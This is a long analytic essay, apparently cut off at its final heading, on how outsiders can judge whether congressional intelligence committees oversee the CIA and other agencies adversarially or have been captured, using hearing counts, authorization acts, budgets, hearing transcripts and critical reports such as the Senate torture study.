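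Even public hearings can be hard to classify consistently. The Center describes "a number of open hearings" in the House committee's Russia investigation, but its House table lists no investigative hearings for 2017–18. All four investigative hearings it lists for the Senate were on the same subject. Seven of the 19 House hearings in that Congress fit neither of the Center's two categories.

These problems matter less when the same people count the same committee's hearings by the same rules every year. Even then, the count can change a lot for reasons unrelated to independence. The Senate committee's total fell from 146 in 2017–18 to 91 in 2019–20 under the same chairman, Richard Burr. Covid-19 explains part of the fall, and the Center regards the lower figure as roughly normal. The counts are no evidence that Burr had become less willing to challenge the agencies.

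### What leads committees to hold hearings

Studies of Congress as a whole have better data, and they help explain why the number of hearings rises and falls. In *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, McGrath counted the days each of forty standing committees spent on oversight hearings each year from 1947 to 2006, leaving out hearings about new legislation. His theory was that hearings take time and effort, so a committee will hold them mainly when it expects an agency to do something the committee dislikes.

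To test this, McGrath measured the ideological distance between each committee's median member and the president, whom he used as a proxy for the agencies. Greater distance led to more hearings only when different parties controlled the committee and the presidency. In those cases, doubling the distance from 0.4 to 0.8 on his scale raised the expected number of hearing days for a House committee from about 25 to 39 a year.

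McGrath's result gives some support to using hearings as a sign of conflict, because committees hold fewer hearings about agencies they agree with. But an outsider can't tell from the number of hearings whether the agreement came from capture, a shared party or honest judgment. A change of party control could also produce a burst of hearings without making the overseers more independent of the agencies.

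A later study complicates the link between hearings and conflict. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, asked why Congress holds so many hearings when one party controls both branches. In data from 1947 to 2010, they found that hearings surged in the first two years after a new president joined a congressional majority of the same party. Each chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year in those periods than during longer-established one-party control, an increase of more than 28 percent on the average. They could not statistically distinguish this increase from the one that occurs when different parties control the two branches.

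The burst was larger when the other party had held the White House for longer. MacDonald and McGrath infer that committees were using hearings to help friendly new officials reverse their predecessors' policies. Their evidence that committees in these periods favored ideological allies comes from separate data for 1999 to 2011 that list the agency at each hearing. They say they can't prove the hearings were constructive. But if committees sometimes hold more hearings to work with an agency, a rising count could mean that the overseers and the agency are growing closer.

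McGrath's earlier study covered only standing committees, so it left out the intelligence committees. The later study's figure of 85 days comes from totals for all the committees in a chamber, which do not show how the intelligence committees behaved. The two studies show what can drive hearings in general, but applying them to intelligence requires some caution, especially since intelligence hearings attract so little publicity.

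The law professor Brian Feinstein also studied how committees decide whether to hold a hearing, and his conclusion bears more directly on capture. His *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) starts from the fact that a committee can hold a hearing by itself but usually needs the rest of Congress to punish an agency. A public hearing draws other members' attention to an agency they may have been ignoring, and they may then pass a law that the committee doesn't want. A committee whose views differ from those of its chamber therefore has reason to avoid holding one.

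Consistent with this reasoning, Feinstein estimates that a hearing on a given problem was 10.6 percent more likely when the committee's views were relatively close to the chamber's than when they were relatively far apart. If an intelligence committee is much friendlier to an agency than the Senate as a whole, its members have good reason to avoid an open hearing about the agency's failures, since other senators might respond by restricting the agency. They have no such reason to avoid closed hearings, which most other senators never hear about. A captured committee could therefore hold closed sessions every week and almost never hold an open one about a failure, but a committee that was simply careful with secrets might do the same.

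### Whether hearings change what agencies do

A count of hearings would matter more if hearings reliably changed agencies' behavior. Feinstein tested whether they do, using 14,431 agency infractions from 1991 to 2012. An infraction was any criticism of an agency that might plausibly lead to a hearing, such as a complaint about wasteful contracts, lax enforcement or an official's misconduct. Most came from reports by inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. The rest came from the Government Accountability Office's lists of management problems and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein checked which infractions led to one of 5,202 oversight hearings within a year, and whether the same agency was criticized for the same kind of problem in the year after that.

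Feinstein paired each infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Committees may choose problems that are unusually easy or hard to solve, which would have made a simple comparison of the two groups misleading. The infractions in each pair concerned the same subject and arose in the same Congress, and he matched them as closely as he could on the type of agency, the amount of press attention, and how far the agency, the committee and Congress agreed politically.

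Problems that received a hearing recurred 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for those that did not. This is a relative reduction of 18.5 percent, or about 47 fewer recurring infractions a year across the government. For the most politically charged infractions, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

One of Feinstein's examples shows how uneven the effect can be. In January 2002 an inspector general criticized the federal road safety agency for missing deadlines that Congress had set after a scandal over faulty tires. A House subcommittee attacked the agency's delays at a hearing the next month. Within nine months, the agency finished the first phase of an overdue vehicle-defect database. The hearing also dealt with an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings, but more than two and a half years later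 the agency still had no valid rule.

Feinstein acknowledges that the method can't rule out every difference between the paired infractions. Some problems may matter more to donors or to particular legislators, for instance. He also notes that the study may understate the influence of oversight, because it cannot capture anticipatory oversight. Applying the method to secret agencies raises another difficulty. The study counted a problem as resolved when inspectors, auditors and newspapers stopped mentioning it, so an agency that had learned to hide the problem would look as if it had reformed.

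*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by studying "improper payments", which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties want fewer of them, and auditors estimate them every year from samples of an agency's records. The paper compares these estimates with hearings held between fiscal years 2000 and 2021. After an agency's officials testified about improper payments, the agency's rate of such payments usually fell slightly in later years. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the one-point annual drop that federal budget officials had once described as a success for a single program. Across all the programs that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite decades of hearings and several new laws.

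In the year of the hearing itself, reported improper payments tended to go up. Ban and Hill think this was because agencies looked harder and found more errors. The same could happen in a secret agency, so a rise in reported violations just after a hearing may mean that the hearing worked.

Together the two studies suggest that open hearings have a real but modest effect. I would expect closed hearings to have a weaker one.

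Much of a hearing's pressure on an agency comes from publicity, as a committee's staff director told Ban and Hill: "Things aren't prioritized without public attention". A closed hearing brings no publicity and alerts few other members of Congress. Intelligence agencies can also appeal to the appropriators if a committee threatens their budgets. But Selin argues that oversight can influence an agency even if the public never sees it, because gathering information takes effort, which shows how much legislators care. Officials who watch a senator spend months on a classified program have reason to take that senator's objections seriously.

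### What a high count can show

The Senate committee usually meets in closed session twice a week, for about two hours each time, to hear from intelligence officials. This schedule alone produces a high count of hearings. Both members who wanted to challenge the agencies and members who merely enjoyed hearing secrets would attend. The agencies might also welcome the sessions as a chance to explain their programs to people who vote on their budgets.

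Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress immediately and fully on every intelligence program, because "briefings are only as good as the questions asked in them". A committee could receive far more information and hold far more sessions while testing very little of what it heard.

Preparation is one difference between a hearing and a briefing. A former staff director of a House committee told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of hearings took perhaps a hundred hours of staff work. At that rate, the Senate Intelligence Committee's four hours a week would require 400 hours of preparation, or about ten people working full time, which is nearly a third of the 34 full-time staff it had in 2007. If the staff spend far less time than that, members are probably relying on what the agency presents. One intelligence staff member gave Zegart an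 estimate that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified materials.

Outsiders would learn more from a list of who testified than from the number of sessions. However often it meets, a committee cannot check what an agency tells it unless it also hears from others, such as inspectors general, former employees and independent scientists. Hearing titles like "Ongoing intelligence activities" do not show who testified, although a committee could often publish the types of witness it heard without revealing secrets.

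### What a low count can show

A low count is easier to misread, because staff do so much of the work and it doesn't add to the number of hearings. According to the account that the Federation of American Scientists publicized, a handful of budget staff wrote most of the detailed recommendations to create, cut, expand or end intelligence programs, and the members then decided on them. The Lugar Center notes that the Senate committee's staff also carry out what the committee calls "daily oversight", and that a separate audit team conducts longer inquiries.

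The largest omission is in the Senate figures for 2009 to 2014, which contain no investigative hearings. During those years the committee's staff investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They produced a long and damning report, and the committee published a summary of it in December 2014. The investigative column therefore misses one of the most adversarial episodes in the committee's history.

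Few hearings don't prove that staff are hard at work either, since staff who pass along an agency's requests with light edits would leave the same public record. A low count is a reason for outsiders to look for other products of staff work, such as audits and reports. If those are also missing year after year, neglect or capture becomes more likely.

The share of hearings that are open has similar limits. Secrecy rules lower it for every intelligence committee, and a friendly committee can hold open hearings to praise an agency or to publicize the threats that justify its budget. A single open hearing on a failure that the agency wanted to keep from the public is more informative, because by holding it the committee loses some of the agency's goodwill and invites the rest of Congress to act.

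## Laws passed and budgets changed

Congress can question an agency in a hearing, but it usually needs a law to reduce the agency's powers or budget. Laws and budgets are therefore the obvious place to look for the penalties that adversarial oversight requires. Most laws are also public and easy to count. But committees also use laws and budgets to reward agencies, and most of the intelligence budget is secret.

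### Counting bills

Besides hearings, Zegart counted the bills that four Senate committees considered between 1985 and 2005.

| Senate committee | Bills considered per year, on average |
|---|---|
| Commerce | 241 |
| Banking | 161 |
| Foreign Relations | 118 |
| Intelligence | 6 |

Much of this gap comes from the subjects the committees cover. Companies and constituents ask senators for bills about banks, shipping and broadcasting, but hardly anyone asks for bills about spy satellites. Senators also can't write bills to fix programs they don't know exist. The Intelligence Committee mainly produces one bill, the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, so it would rank last however hard its members worked.

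A tally of bills would count the intelligence authorization act as one, however much it contains. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill with 68 sections, on subjects from drones near CIA buildings to bereavement leave. The bill also incorporates a secret schedule of spending limits, which "has the legal status of public law" although the public can't read it.

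### Years without an authorization act

Congress is supposed to pass an intelligence authorization act every year, so a missing act is more informative than a low count of bills. Congress often passes the act after the fiscal year has begun in October. But the Senate committee acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that fiscal year 2006 was the first since 1978 "to not only begin but also to end" without one.

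| Fiscal years | Intelligence Authorization Act |
|---|---|
| 1979–2005 | Passed for every year before the year ended |
| 2006–2009 | None |
| 2010 | Signed in October 2010, just after the year ended |
| 2011–2017 | Passed for every year, sometimes late |
| 2018–2019 | None until one act covered 2018, 2019 and 2020 together |
| 2020–2026 | Passed for every year, as part of larger bills |

Some recent intelligence authorization acts passed late, which a list of acts doesn't show. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation for FY2014 and FY2015*, the 2014 act passed in July of that year, nine months after the spending it authorized had begun. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Acts* lists the three-year act as a division of the defense authorization act for 2020, which Congress passed after two of the three years were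 over.

In years without an intelligence authorization act, the agencies still received their funds, but without the limits and reporting duties that the intelligence committees had drafted. The law requires Congress to authorize intelligence activities specifically, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* explains that one-sentence catchall provisions in defense appropriations acts met this requirement. CNAS's *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019) adds that the committees' expertise has less influence in such years, although the uncertainty also makes it harder for the agencies to plan.

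The Federation of American Scientists thought this suited the CIA. In March 2007 the agency gave a medal to Senator Pat Roberts, who had chaired the Senate committee from 2003 until that January, and called his leadership "exemplary". The medal shows that the CIA was pleased with Roberts, but it doesn't show why, since an agency might also honor a demanding chairman it had come to respect.

A missing act is not always the committee's fault, because both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it. In 2008 Congress passed an authorization act that would have restricted CIA interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, but President George W. Bush vetoed it. That year looks the same as 2006 in the table, although Congress had tried to impose a serious limit on the CIA. Anyone using missed acts as an indicator should therefore check where each bill stopped. If the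 committee never finished it, neglect or capture is a possible explanation. If another committee blocked it, the intelligence committee may simply have been weak. If the president vetoed it, that suggests Congress was challenging the executive branch.

The run of acts since 2010 shows that the committees have recovered their routine. This is a sign of effort but weak evidence of independence, since a captured committee could also pass an act every year. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its bill for fiscal year 2027 in May by 14 votes to 3, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version in July. The Senate committee printed minority views with that bill, as it had with its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Unlike a vote count, published dissents show whether a member found a bill too lenient or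 too strict.

### Laws that constrain and laws that empower

Several laws have limited what the agencies can do. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 required a presidential finding and a report to Congress for covert action. The Boland Amendments of 1982 to 1984 first barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the government of Nicaragua, and later barred it from supporting the rebels' military operations at all. A 1980 act required agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed. After the Iran-contra affair, a 1991 act required the president to put covert action findings in writing and prohibited retroactive findings.

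Other laws give the agencies more power or more secrecy. In 1984 Congress allowed the CIA to stop searching its operational files in response to public requests for documents. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 widened surveillance powers, and the government later used one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A count of intelligence laws would not distinguish the Patriot Act from a Boland Amendment, which restricted what the agencies could do.

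Subtracting the laws that weaken oversight from those that strengthen it wouldn't solve the problem, because many laws do both. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 created a broad duty to inform the intelligence committees, but it also cut the number of committees that had to hear about covert action from eight to two. The Congressional Research Service notes that the broad duty was already in an executive order President Carter issued in 1978. Putting it in a statute stopped later presidents from revoking it on their own, but changed little at the time.

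Expiry dates also complicate the count of laws passed. CNAS observes that since the Patriot Act, Congress has more often given surveillance powers an end date, so it must vote every few years on whether to keep them. The agency has to return and defend its power each time, but each renewal adds another law to the count even if that power stays the same.

The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 shows how much one act can mix.

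| Effect on the agencies | Examples from the bill |
|---|---|
| Limits what they may do | Bars the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans |
| Widens what they may do | Gives the CIA law enforcement powers at some facilities of the agency that runs spy satellites |
| Adds a duty to inform Congress | Requires reports on novel uses of AI before the agencies deploy them |
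| Removes a duty to inform Congress | Repeals reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative |

Asking what an agency could do before and after each provision, and whether the agency wanted the change, would be more useful than counting provisions. The best evidence of independence is a limit that a committee passed over the agency's known objections, as Congress did with the Boland Amendments. This test will still miss some limits while they are classified. The intelligence committees first wrote the 1982 restriction on Nicaragua into the classified annex of an authorization act, so outsiders could not have counted it until the House adopted it publicly some months later, by 411 votes to 0.

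### Reports that agencies must file

Congress also uses laws to make agencies report to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* says these laws may require officials to give notice of a decision, describe their actions, set out a plan or study a problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the number of required reports nearly tripled between 1962 and 1968. The watchdog group POGO estimates that agencies complete several thousand a year.

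Nobody has a full count of the reports that committees demand. The number would in principle be a good measure of a committee's effort, because each demand takes little of the members' time and continues to produce information for years. POGO found that no office was responsible for tracking the reports, so even Congress couldn't always find them. A law passed in 2022 requires agencies to send many of them to a central publisher, but the requirement does not cover all of them, according to the Government Publishing Office's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports*. Classified reports do not appear in the publisher's collection.

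Selin and her co-author Grace Moore call mandated reports a common oversight technique but did not count them. They counted three other forms of oversight from 1999 to 2021 for the committee in each chamber with the broadest oversight powers.

| Form of oversight | Number |
|---|---|
| Documents that GAO sent to the committees | 6,248 |
| Oversight hearings | 3,061 |
| Oversight reports by the committees, their members or staff | 744 |

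Only about 42 percent of the committees' own reports had any connection to a hearing, so counting hearings would have missed most of them. Selin and Moore also found little relationship between any of the three counts and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. This suggests that written oversight depends less on party conflict than studies of hearings imply. But the finding may not apply to the intelligence committees, which get much less help from GAO.

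For intelligence, the content of the required reports matters more than the number, because a count treats reports that agencies welcome the same as reports they would rather avoid. In its report on the 2027 bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee asks the director of national intelligence to assess how well the agencies follow China's plans for the space between the Earth and the Moon. The assessment must include a plan to "significantly enhance" this work and the funding needed over five years. An agency would be happy to write that report because it is a chance to ask for a larger budget. Another provision requires the director to identify how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, and to issue policies to reduce the risks. That report could expose practices that the agencies would prefer not to explain.

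How a committee responds when it doesn't receive information also matters. The committee complains that it has historically not received timely notice when agency heads declassify sensitive material, and its bill would legally require that notice. A captured committee would be more likely to let the matter drop.

### What a budget measure would need

The ideal budget indicator would compare three amounts for every program: the president's request, the amount the intelligence committee authorizes, and the amount Congress finally appropriates. The difference between the first two shows how far the committee departed from the request, and the difference between the last two shows whether Congress followed the committee.

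Together, the two differences could help distinguish a weak committee from a captured one. A committee is weak if it often cuts programs that Congress then funds anyway. A captured committee would rarely depart from the budget request unless the agency wanted it to.

Differences between what an agency requests and what the committee authorizes have to be measured program by program, because cuts and increases cancel out in a total. Suppose an agency requests $100 million for each of two programs, and the committee authorizes $60 million for one and $140 million for the other. The total is still $200 million, which looks like perfect agreement. Adding the $40 million cut to the $40 million increase gives $80 million in changes, or 40 percent of the request.

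The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a total of about $1.07 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which differs from the president's request by only $25 million, or about 0.002 percent. But the committee also reports adding about $92 billion above the discretionary request for munitions, shipbuilding and other priorities. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026) similarly describes lawmakers who supported some of the administration's spending ambitions but contested how the Pentagon would spend the money.

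The ideal measure would also include money that a committee withholds until an agency meets a condition. For instance, a committee might release half of a program's funds at once and the rest only after the agency delivers an independent test of the program. This lets the committee pressure the agency without ending a program it supports.

Almost all intelligence budget figures are secret. In April 2026, the director of national intelligence disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most non-military intelligence spending. The Senate committee put its own recommendations in a classified annex, explaining that secrecy "precludes any further disclosure" of their details. All senators may read the annex under the committee's rules, but they may not make its contents public.

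Outsiders can compare the totals, because after each year ends the director also publishes the amount appropriated. For fiscal year 2020 the president requested $62.8 billion for the program and Congress appropriated $62.7 billion. Outsiders can't tell from these totals whether the committees left nearly every line alone or moved billions of dollars from one program to another. The totals also give only *r* and *f*, so they leave out the intelligence committees' own decisions.

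### Going around the committee

The omission of *a* is serious because agencies can get money from the appropriators after an intelligence committee has refused it. Tim Roemer, a former member of the House intelligence committee, testified that officials "game the system" by going to "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee" after his committee had studied a program for months or even years.

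The best-known example is a satellite program that Senator Rockefeller denounced in 2004 as "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security", though secrecy prevented him from naming it. His committee voted twice to end the program, but comparing *r* with *f* would not have revealed those votes.

The committee did better in some later disputes. In 2009 a staff member told Zegart that the Senate, with support from both parties, had objected to three satellite programs in the previous five years. Two had ended, and the third was still in dispute. The staff member said the programs had kept their funding "longer than they should have been." A budget indicator would therefore need to cover several years of each program's funding, since a committee that loses at first may eventually win.

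Zegart says the appropriators are willing to approve such requests partly because of their workload. For fiscal year 2010 the Senate's defense subcommittee had 19 members and seven professional staff to handle $636 billion.

| Senate appropriations subcommittee | Budget per senator | Budget per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | $33.5 billion | $90.9 billion |
| Labor, health and education | $11.7 billion | $81.6 billion |
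| Homeland security | $2.9 billion | $14.3 billion |

These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. Each member of the labor, health and education staff was responsible for nearly as much money, and routine spending takes less study per dollar than a new satellite. About $203 billion of the 2027 defense bill is for military pay and benefits, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

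Christopher Bond, a former vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave more direct evidence. He said the defense subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes", less time than his own committee spent debating a single issue. In that time the appropriators could hardly weigh an agency's appeal against the intelligence committee's reasons for a cut. The defense bill has since grown by more than two-thirds, without adjusting for inflation. Split among seven staff, it would now come to about $153 billion each.

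The two Senate committees tried to improve coordination in 2007 by letting their staff attend each other's intelligence hearings. Bond called the agreement "weak". The agencies also have a reason to prefer the present arrangement. The Congressional Research Service reports that some in the intelligence community think hiding their budget within the defense bill has protected it from scrutiny and helped it grow.

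### Interpreting cuts and increases

Even an outsider who could see every line of the budget would need to know what the agency wanted to tell whether a committee was adversarial or captured. The president makes the budget request, and the agency may privately want more. A committee that adds money could be rejecting the president's judgment while giving the agency what it wanted.

An agency's leaders can also welcome cuts. The Senate's 2027 bill would transfer the National Intelligence University from the director of national intelligence to the National Defense University. The director's office would lose a responsibility, but the director had already decided on the move, and the committee supported it. The committee may well have honestly agreed, but the transfer would look like a challenge on a list of reductions. A captured committee could go further and cut the budget of an agency's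 inspector general, which would reduce scrutiny of the agency while the saving appeared in the accounts as restraint.

Officials can also prepare for cuts. Selin and Moore cite research suggesting that legislative review sometimes leads officials to propose more extreme policies than they otherwise would. Similarly, an agency that expects a 10 percent budget cut can ask for about 11 percent more than it needs. The committee can then announce a cut, and the agency still gets the money it needs. The intelligence committee can also look tough without harming the agency by making a cut that everyone expects the appropriators to reverse.

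A budget increase is adversarial when it pays for someone to test the agency's claims. A committee might give an inspector general more auditors, fund an independent test of a satellite, or pay for a rival program that could show that the agency's preferred one is a poor choice. For example, the 2027 Senate bill requires the intelligence community's research agency to study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The study costs money, but its findings could embarrass the agencies or lead to new limits.

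Many budget increases are harder to classify. The House committee's bill for 2027 would raise spending on advanced AI models and also expand the committee's oversight authority, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. A reader could cite the spending as evidence of capture or the new authority as evidence of independence. Knowing whether the agencies could spend the money before the new oversight was working would reveal more.

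Withholding funds until an agency meets a condition is harder to misread than a budget cut or increase, because few agencies want their money delayed and the condition usually requires something they haven't done voluntarily. A friendly committee can still set conditions that the agency was about to meet anyway, or release the money when the agency fails to meet them. The committees could help outsiders judge this by publishing how many conditions they set each year, how many the agencies met, and how often the committees held back money over unmet conditions. These figures would not have to identify any program.

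## Questions asked and critical reports published

Transcripts of open hearings and published reports show some of what committee members said to the agencies, which a count of hearings or a budget total leaves out. An outsider can read the questions a senator asked a CIA director and compare a committee's conclusions with the agency's own account. The content of hearings and reports is therefore better evidence of independence than a count, although members choose their words knowing the public will read them.

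### Softball and hardball questions

Johnson's 1994 study, *Playing Ball with the CIA*, examined how members of the two intelligence committees questioned CIA witnesses at public hearings between 1975 and 1990. Members who played "softball" acted as the agency's advocates, or even its protectors, while those who played "hardball" cross-examined officials in detail about how well their programs had performed. His later summary gives the direction of the main differences but no percentages for the two kinds of questioning.

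| Comparison | What Johnson found |
|---|---|
| Routine hearings and scandals | Questioning usually leaned towards advocacy, but most members turned to hardball when the subject was a scandal |
| Senate and House | The Senate committee was more adversarial |
| Individual members | The quality of questions varied greatly, and Republicans were more inclined to defer to the executive branch |
| Attendance | On average about a third of members came to routine hearings, while scandals drew both members and television crews |

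Some questioning fitted neither category. Barry Goldwater used a discussion of intelligence to complain that Congress had "more leaks than the men's room at Anheuser-Busch".

The party difference is hard to interpret because Republicans held the White House for twelve of the sixteen years. A Republican who deferred to the executive branch was usually also deferring to a president of his own party. The difference between the chambers is more surprising. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1986 while Democrats controlled the House throughout, so judging by party alone, one would have expected the Senate committee to be gentler in those years.

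Hardball questions during a scandal are weak evidence of independence. Once newspapers have exposed an illegal operation, even a friendly member has reason to look angry on camera. A member gains much less by asking detailed, unwelcome questions at a routine hearing that most colleagues have skipped. A repeat of Johnson's study should therefore grade routine hearings separately, though the sample would be small because the committees held so few public hearings.

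Members may also have been tougher in private, though Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter and attended the closed sessions, wanted harder questions. He testified in 1987 that the committees "could have been more rigorous with me" and that probing questions would have helped him, a complaint an official has little reason to invent.

### What computer coding adds

Researchers can now grade far more statements than one person could read. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park scored about a million statements that members made at 12,820 House committee hearings between 1997 and 2016. She wanted to distinguish statements that send a political message, which she calls grandstanding, from those that seek information.

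Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. Objective descriptions and questions that sought facts or expert opinion were at the other end of her scale. She recruited online workers, trained them and kept the 169 who passed a test. They compared paragraphs two at a time and chose the one closer to grandstanding. Each of 3,000 paragraphs appeared in twenty comparisons, and the results determined its score.

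Park then trained statistical models to predict the scores from the words in each paragraph. On 300 paragraphs not used in training, the predictions correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores. That is accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of statements, but the models will score many individual questions wrongly.

The data include the House Intelligence Committee. Park expected more grandstanding on foreign affairs and national security committees, because presidents dominate those subjects and members can do little except talk. As she expected, the same members scored higher on the four committees in this group, averaging 46.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, than on their other committees, where they averaged 44.6. But the Intelligence Committee scored low, and its score was not statistically distinguishable from that of the House's main oversight committee. Park suggests that its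 public transcripts may give a poor picture of its work, since it holds most major hearings behind closed doors.

Even with complete transcripts, Park's scale would not identify a captured committee, because it does not measure Johnson's distinction between helping the agency and testing it. A member who thanks the CIA for its heroism and a member who accuses its director of lying would both score as grandstanders. A request for the raw data behind a claim and a gentle question about staffing would both count as a search for information.

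Her results are still a useful warning about changes in tone. Members grandstanded more after moving from the majority to the minority, especially when the other party also held the White House. Chairs' statements scored about four points lower for grandstanding than those of other members. If a representative becomes much harsher towards an agency after an election, their new role may explain the change better than any new independence.

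In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), Lewallen, Park and Theriault report more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. This resembles Johnson's finding about scandals, and it means a committee could appear to get tougher only because its agenda had changed.

Members also have an electoral reason to grandstand. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, tested whether voters reward it. According to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), she found that members' vote share tended to rise when they grandstanded more than in the previous Congress. Members of the intelligence committees have few chances to grandstand in public, so the annual open hearings on threats to the country are especially tempting. The columnist Walter Pincus writes that more than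 one former intelligence chief has complained to him privately that members use these hearings for political purposes.

Other projects use hearing records in ways that could better suit the study of intelligence oversight. MacDonald (2023) used transcripts of more than 2,700 hearings to follow the House Energy and Commerce Committee over fifty years. He argues that the transcripts are a more valid measure of its oversight than a count of hearing days. Researchers could use the same approach to see whether an intelligence committee had changed over time, without comparing it with committees that work in public.

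Researchers can also study the witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. In related work on officials who testified, Ban, Park and You (2022) identified each official's agency and used crowd-trained scoring to measure an aspect of the information conveyed. *Called to Testify* (Blankshain, Milonopoulos and Reveron, 2025) classifies the witnesses in more than 6,500 appearances before the House Armed Services Committee, which also handles classified programs, as government civilians, military officers or outside experts. The same categories would suit a published list of witnesses at closed intelligence hearings.

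For now, human readers are better at judging whether a question tests an agency. Corey read the Senate committee's open hearings on cyber matters and credited members with actively asking whether the agencies were keeping to the Constitution. To tell a serious question from a show of concern, a reader could check in the transcript whether the member used information the agency had not supplied, whether the member pressed a witness who avoided answering, and whether the committee later obtained what the member had asked for.

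### What to look for in a critical report

A critical report takes far more commitment than a hostile question. Staff may spend years on it, members have to endorse specific conclusions, and the agency can answer in detail. Some of this work never appears in a hearing. Selin describes one such case, a House investigation of "I'm 10-15", an online group for Border Patrol agents, in which staff reviewed the group's posts and e-mails, used inspector general reports, and presented the results in writing.

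Counting critical reports, like counting laws, is a poor way to measure whether overseers are adversarial, because a committee can criticize an agency mildly or for reasons the agency welcomes. Six features of a report are more informative, and an outsider can code each separately.

| Feature | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed findings | Which main conclusions the agency rejected, and why | The agency may be right |
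| The committee's own evidence | Which findings rest on original documents and witnesses instead of agency summaries | The agency may have chosen what to hand over |
| Votes across party lines | Who supported the report from each party | Members may have agreed on something too mild to matter |
| Dissents | Whether dissenters thought the report too harsh or too lenient | Dissenters may be defending a president |
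| A fight over declassification | What the agency wanted to keep secret, and what the committee got published | Some of the secrets may be legitimate |
| Recommendations carried out | What changed, when, and whether the agency wanted the change | Other events may have caused it |

Combining the six measures into a single score would hide the difference between a committee's independence and its power. Original evidence and a fight over secrecy are the strongest signs of independence, while whether recommendations are adopted depends largely on power. A weak but independent committee could write an excellent report and have none of its recommendations adopted.

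### Whose evidence the committee used

The Church Committee of 1975–76, which was independent and had a large staff, took evidence from about 800 witnesses and examined about 110,000 documents. It uncovered drug experiments and FBI smear campaigns against civil rights activists and opponents of the Vietnam War. But a large volume of documents was not always a sign of access. Johnson, who worked for Church at the time, recalls the Defense Department sending a truckload of documents, enough to occupy the committee for weeks, none of them useful.

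In 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks, and the FBI's mistakes before the attacks were a central subject. After accusations that the committee had leaked secrets, its members allowed the FBI to investigate and polygraph the committee. An agency that can question its overseers about their contacts may learn who has been talking to them, and potential witnesses will know this. Finding the source of a leak is a reasonable aim, but the members could have protected their independence by asking for an investigator with no stake in the outcome.

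The CIA resisted the joint inquiry more openly. Its director, George Tenet, spoke for fifty minutes instead of the planned ten, although the co-chair, Senator Bob Graham, asked him to shorten his statement. Tenet also refused to declassify material the committee wanted to publish and withdrew witnesses at the last minute. An aide told Johnson that Graham became tougher in response. The committee's staff still discovered for themselves that an FBI informant in San Diego had known two of the hijackers, but the FBI would not let them interview him.

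These events give the joint inquiry a mixed record. Letting the FBI investigate the committee counts against its independence, but the staff's discoveries and Graham's reaction to the CIA count in its favor. A coder who read only the final report would miss both the concession to the FBI and the obstruction.

The Senate committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation relied even more heavily on original evidence. Between 2009 and 2012, staff reviewed more than six million pages of the agency's cables, e-mails and other records, so they could compare what interrogators had written at the time with what the CIA had told the White House and Congress. According to a document that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published for an Intelligence Committee hearing in June, the staff's main conclusions were that certain techniques were ineffective and abusive, and that policymakers and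 Congress had received a misleading account of them.

The study's staff did not interview the CIA officers involved. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation during much of the study, so officers had reason not to talk. Critics considered the lack of interviews a serious flaw, while defenders replied that the records already included many of the officers' own statements.

Staff also had to do much of their reading at a CIA facility, on computers the agency supplied. In January 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, learned that CIA personnel had searched the part of the network reserved for her staff. The agency wanted to know how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their findings. In July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's part of the network, and the director,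 John Brennan, apologized.

The agency's search is unusually good evidence about the committee, because an agency has little reason to search the computers of overseers who accept its account. The search also shows a weakness in the arrangement, since the staff's independence depended partly on a network owned by the agency they were investigating.

### Disputed findings and secrets

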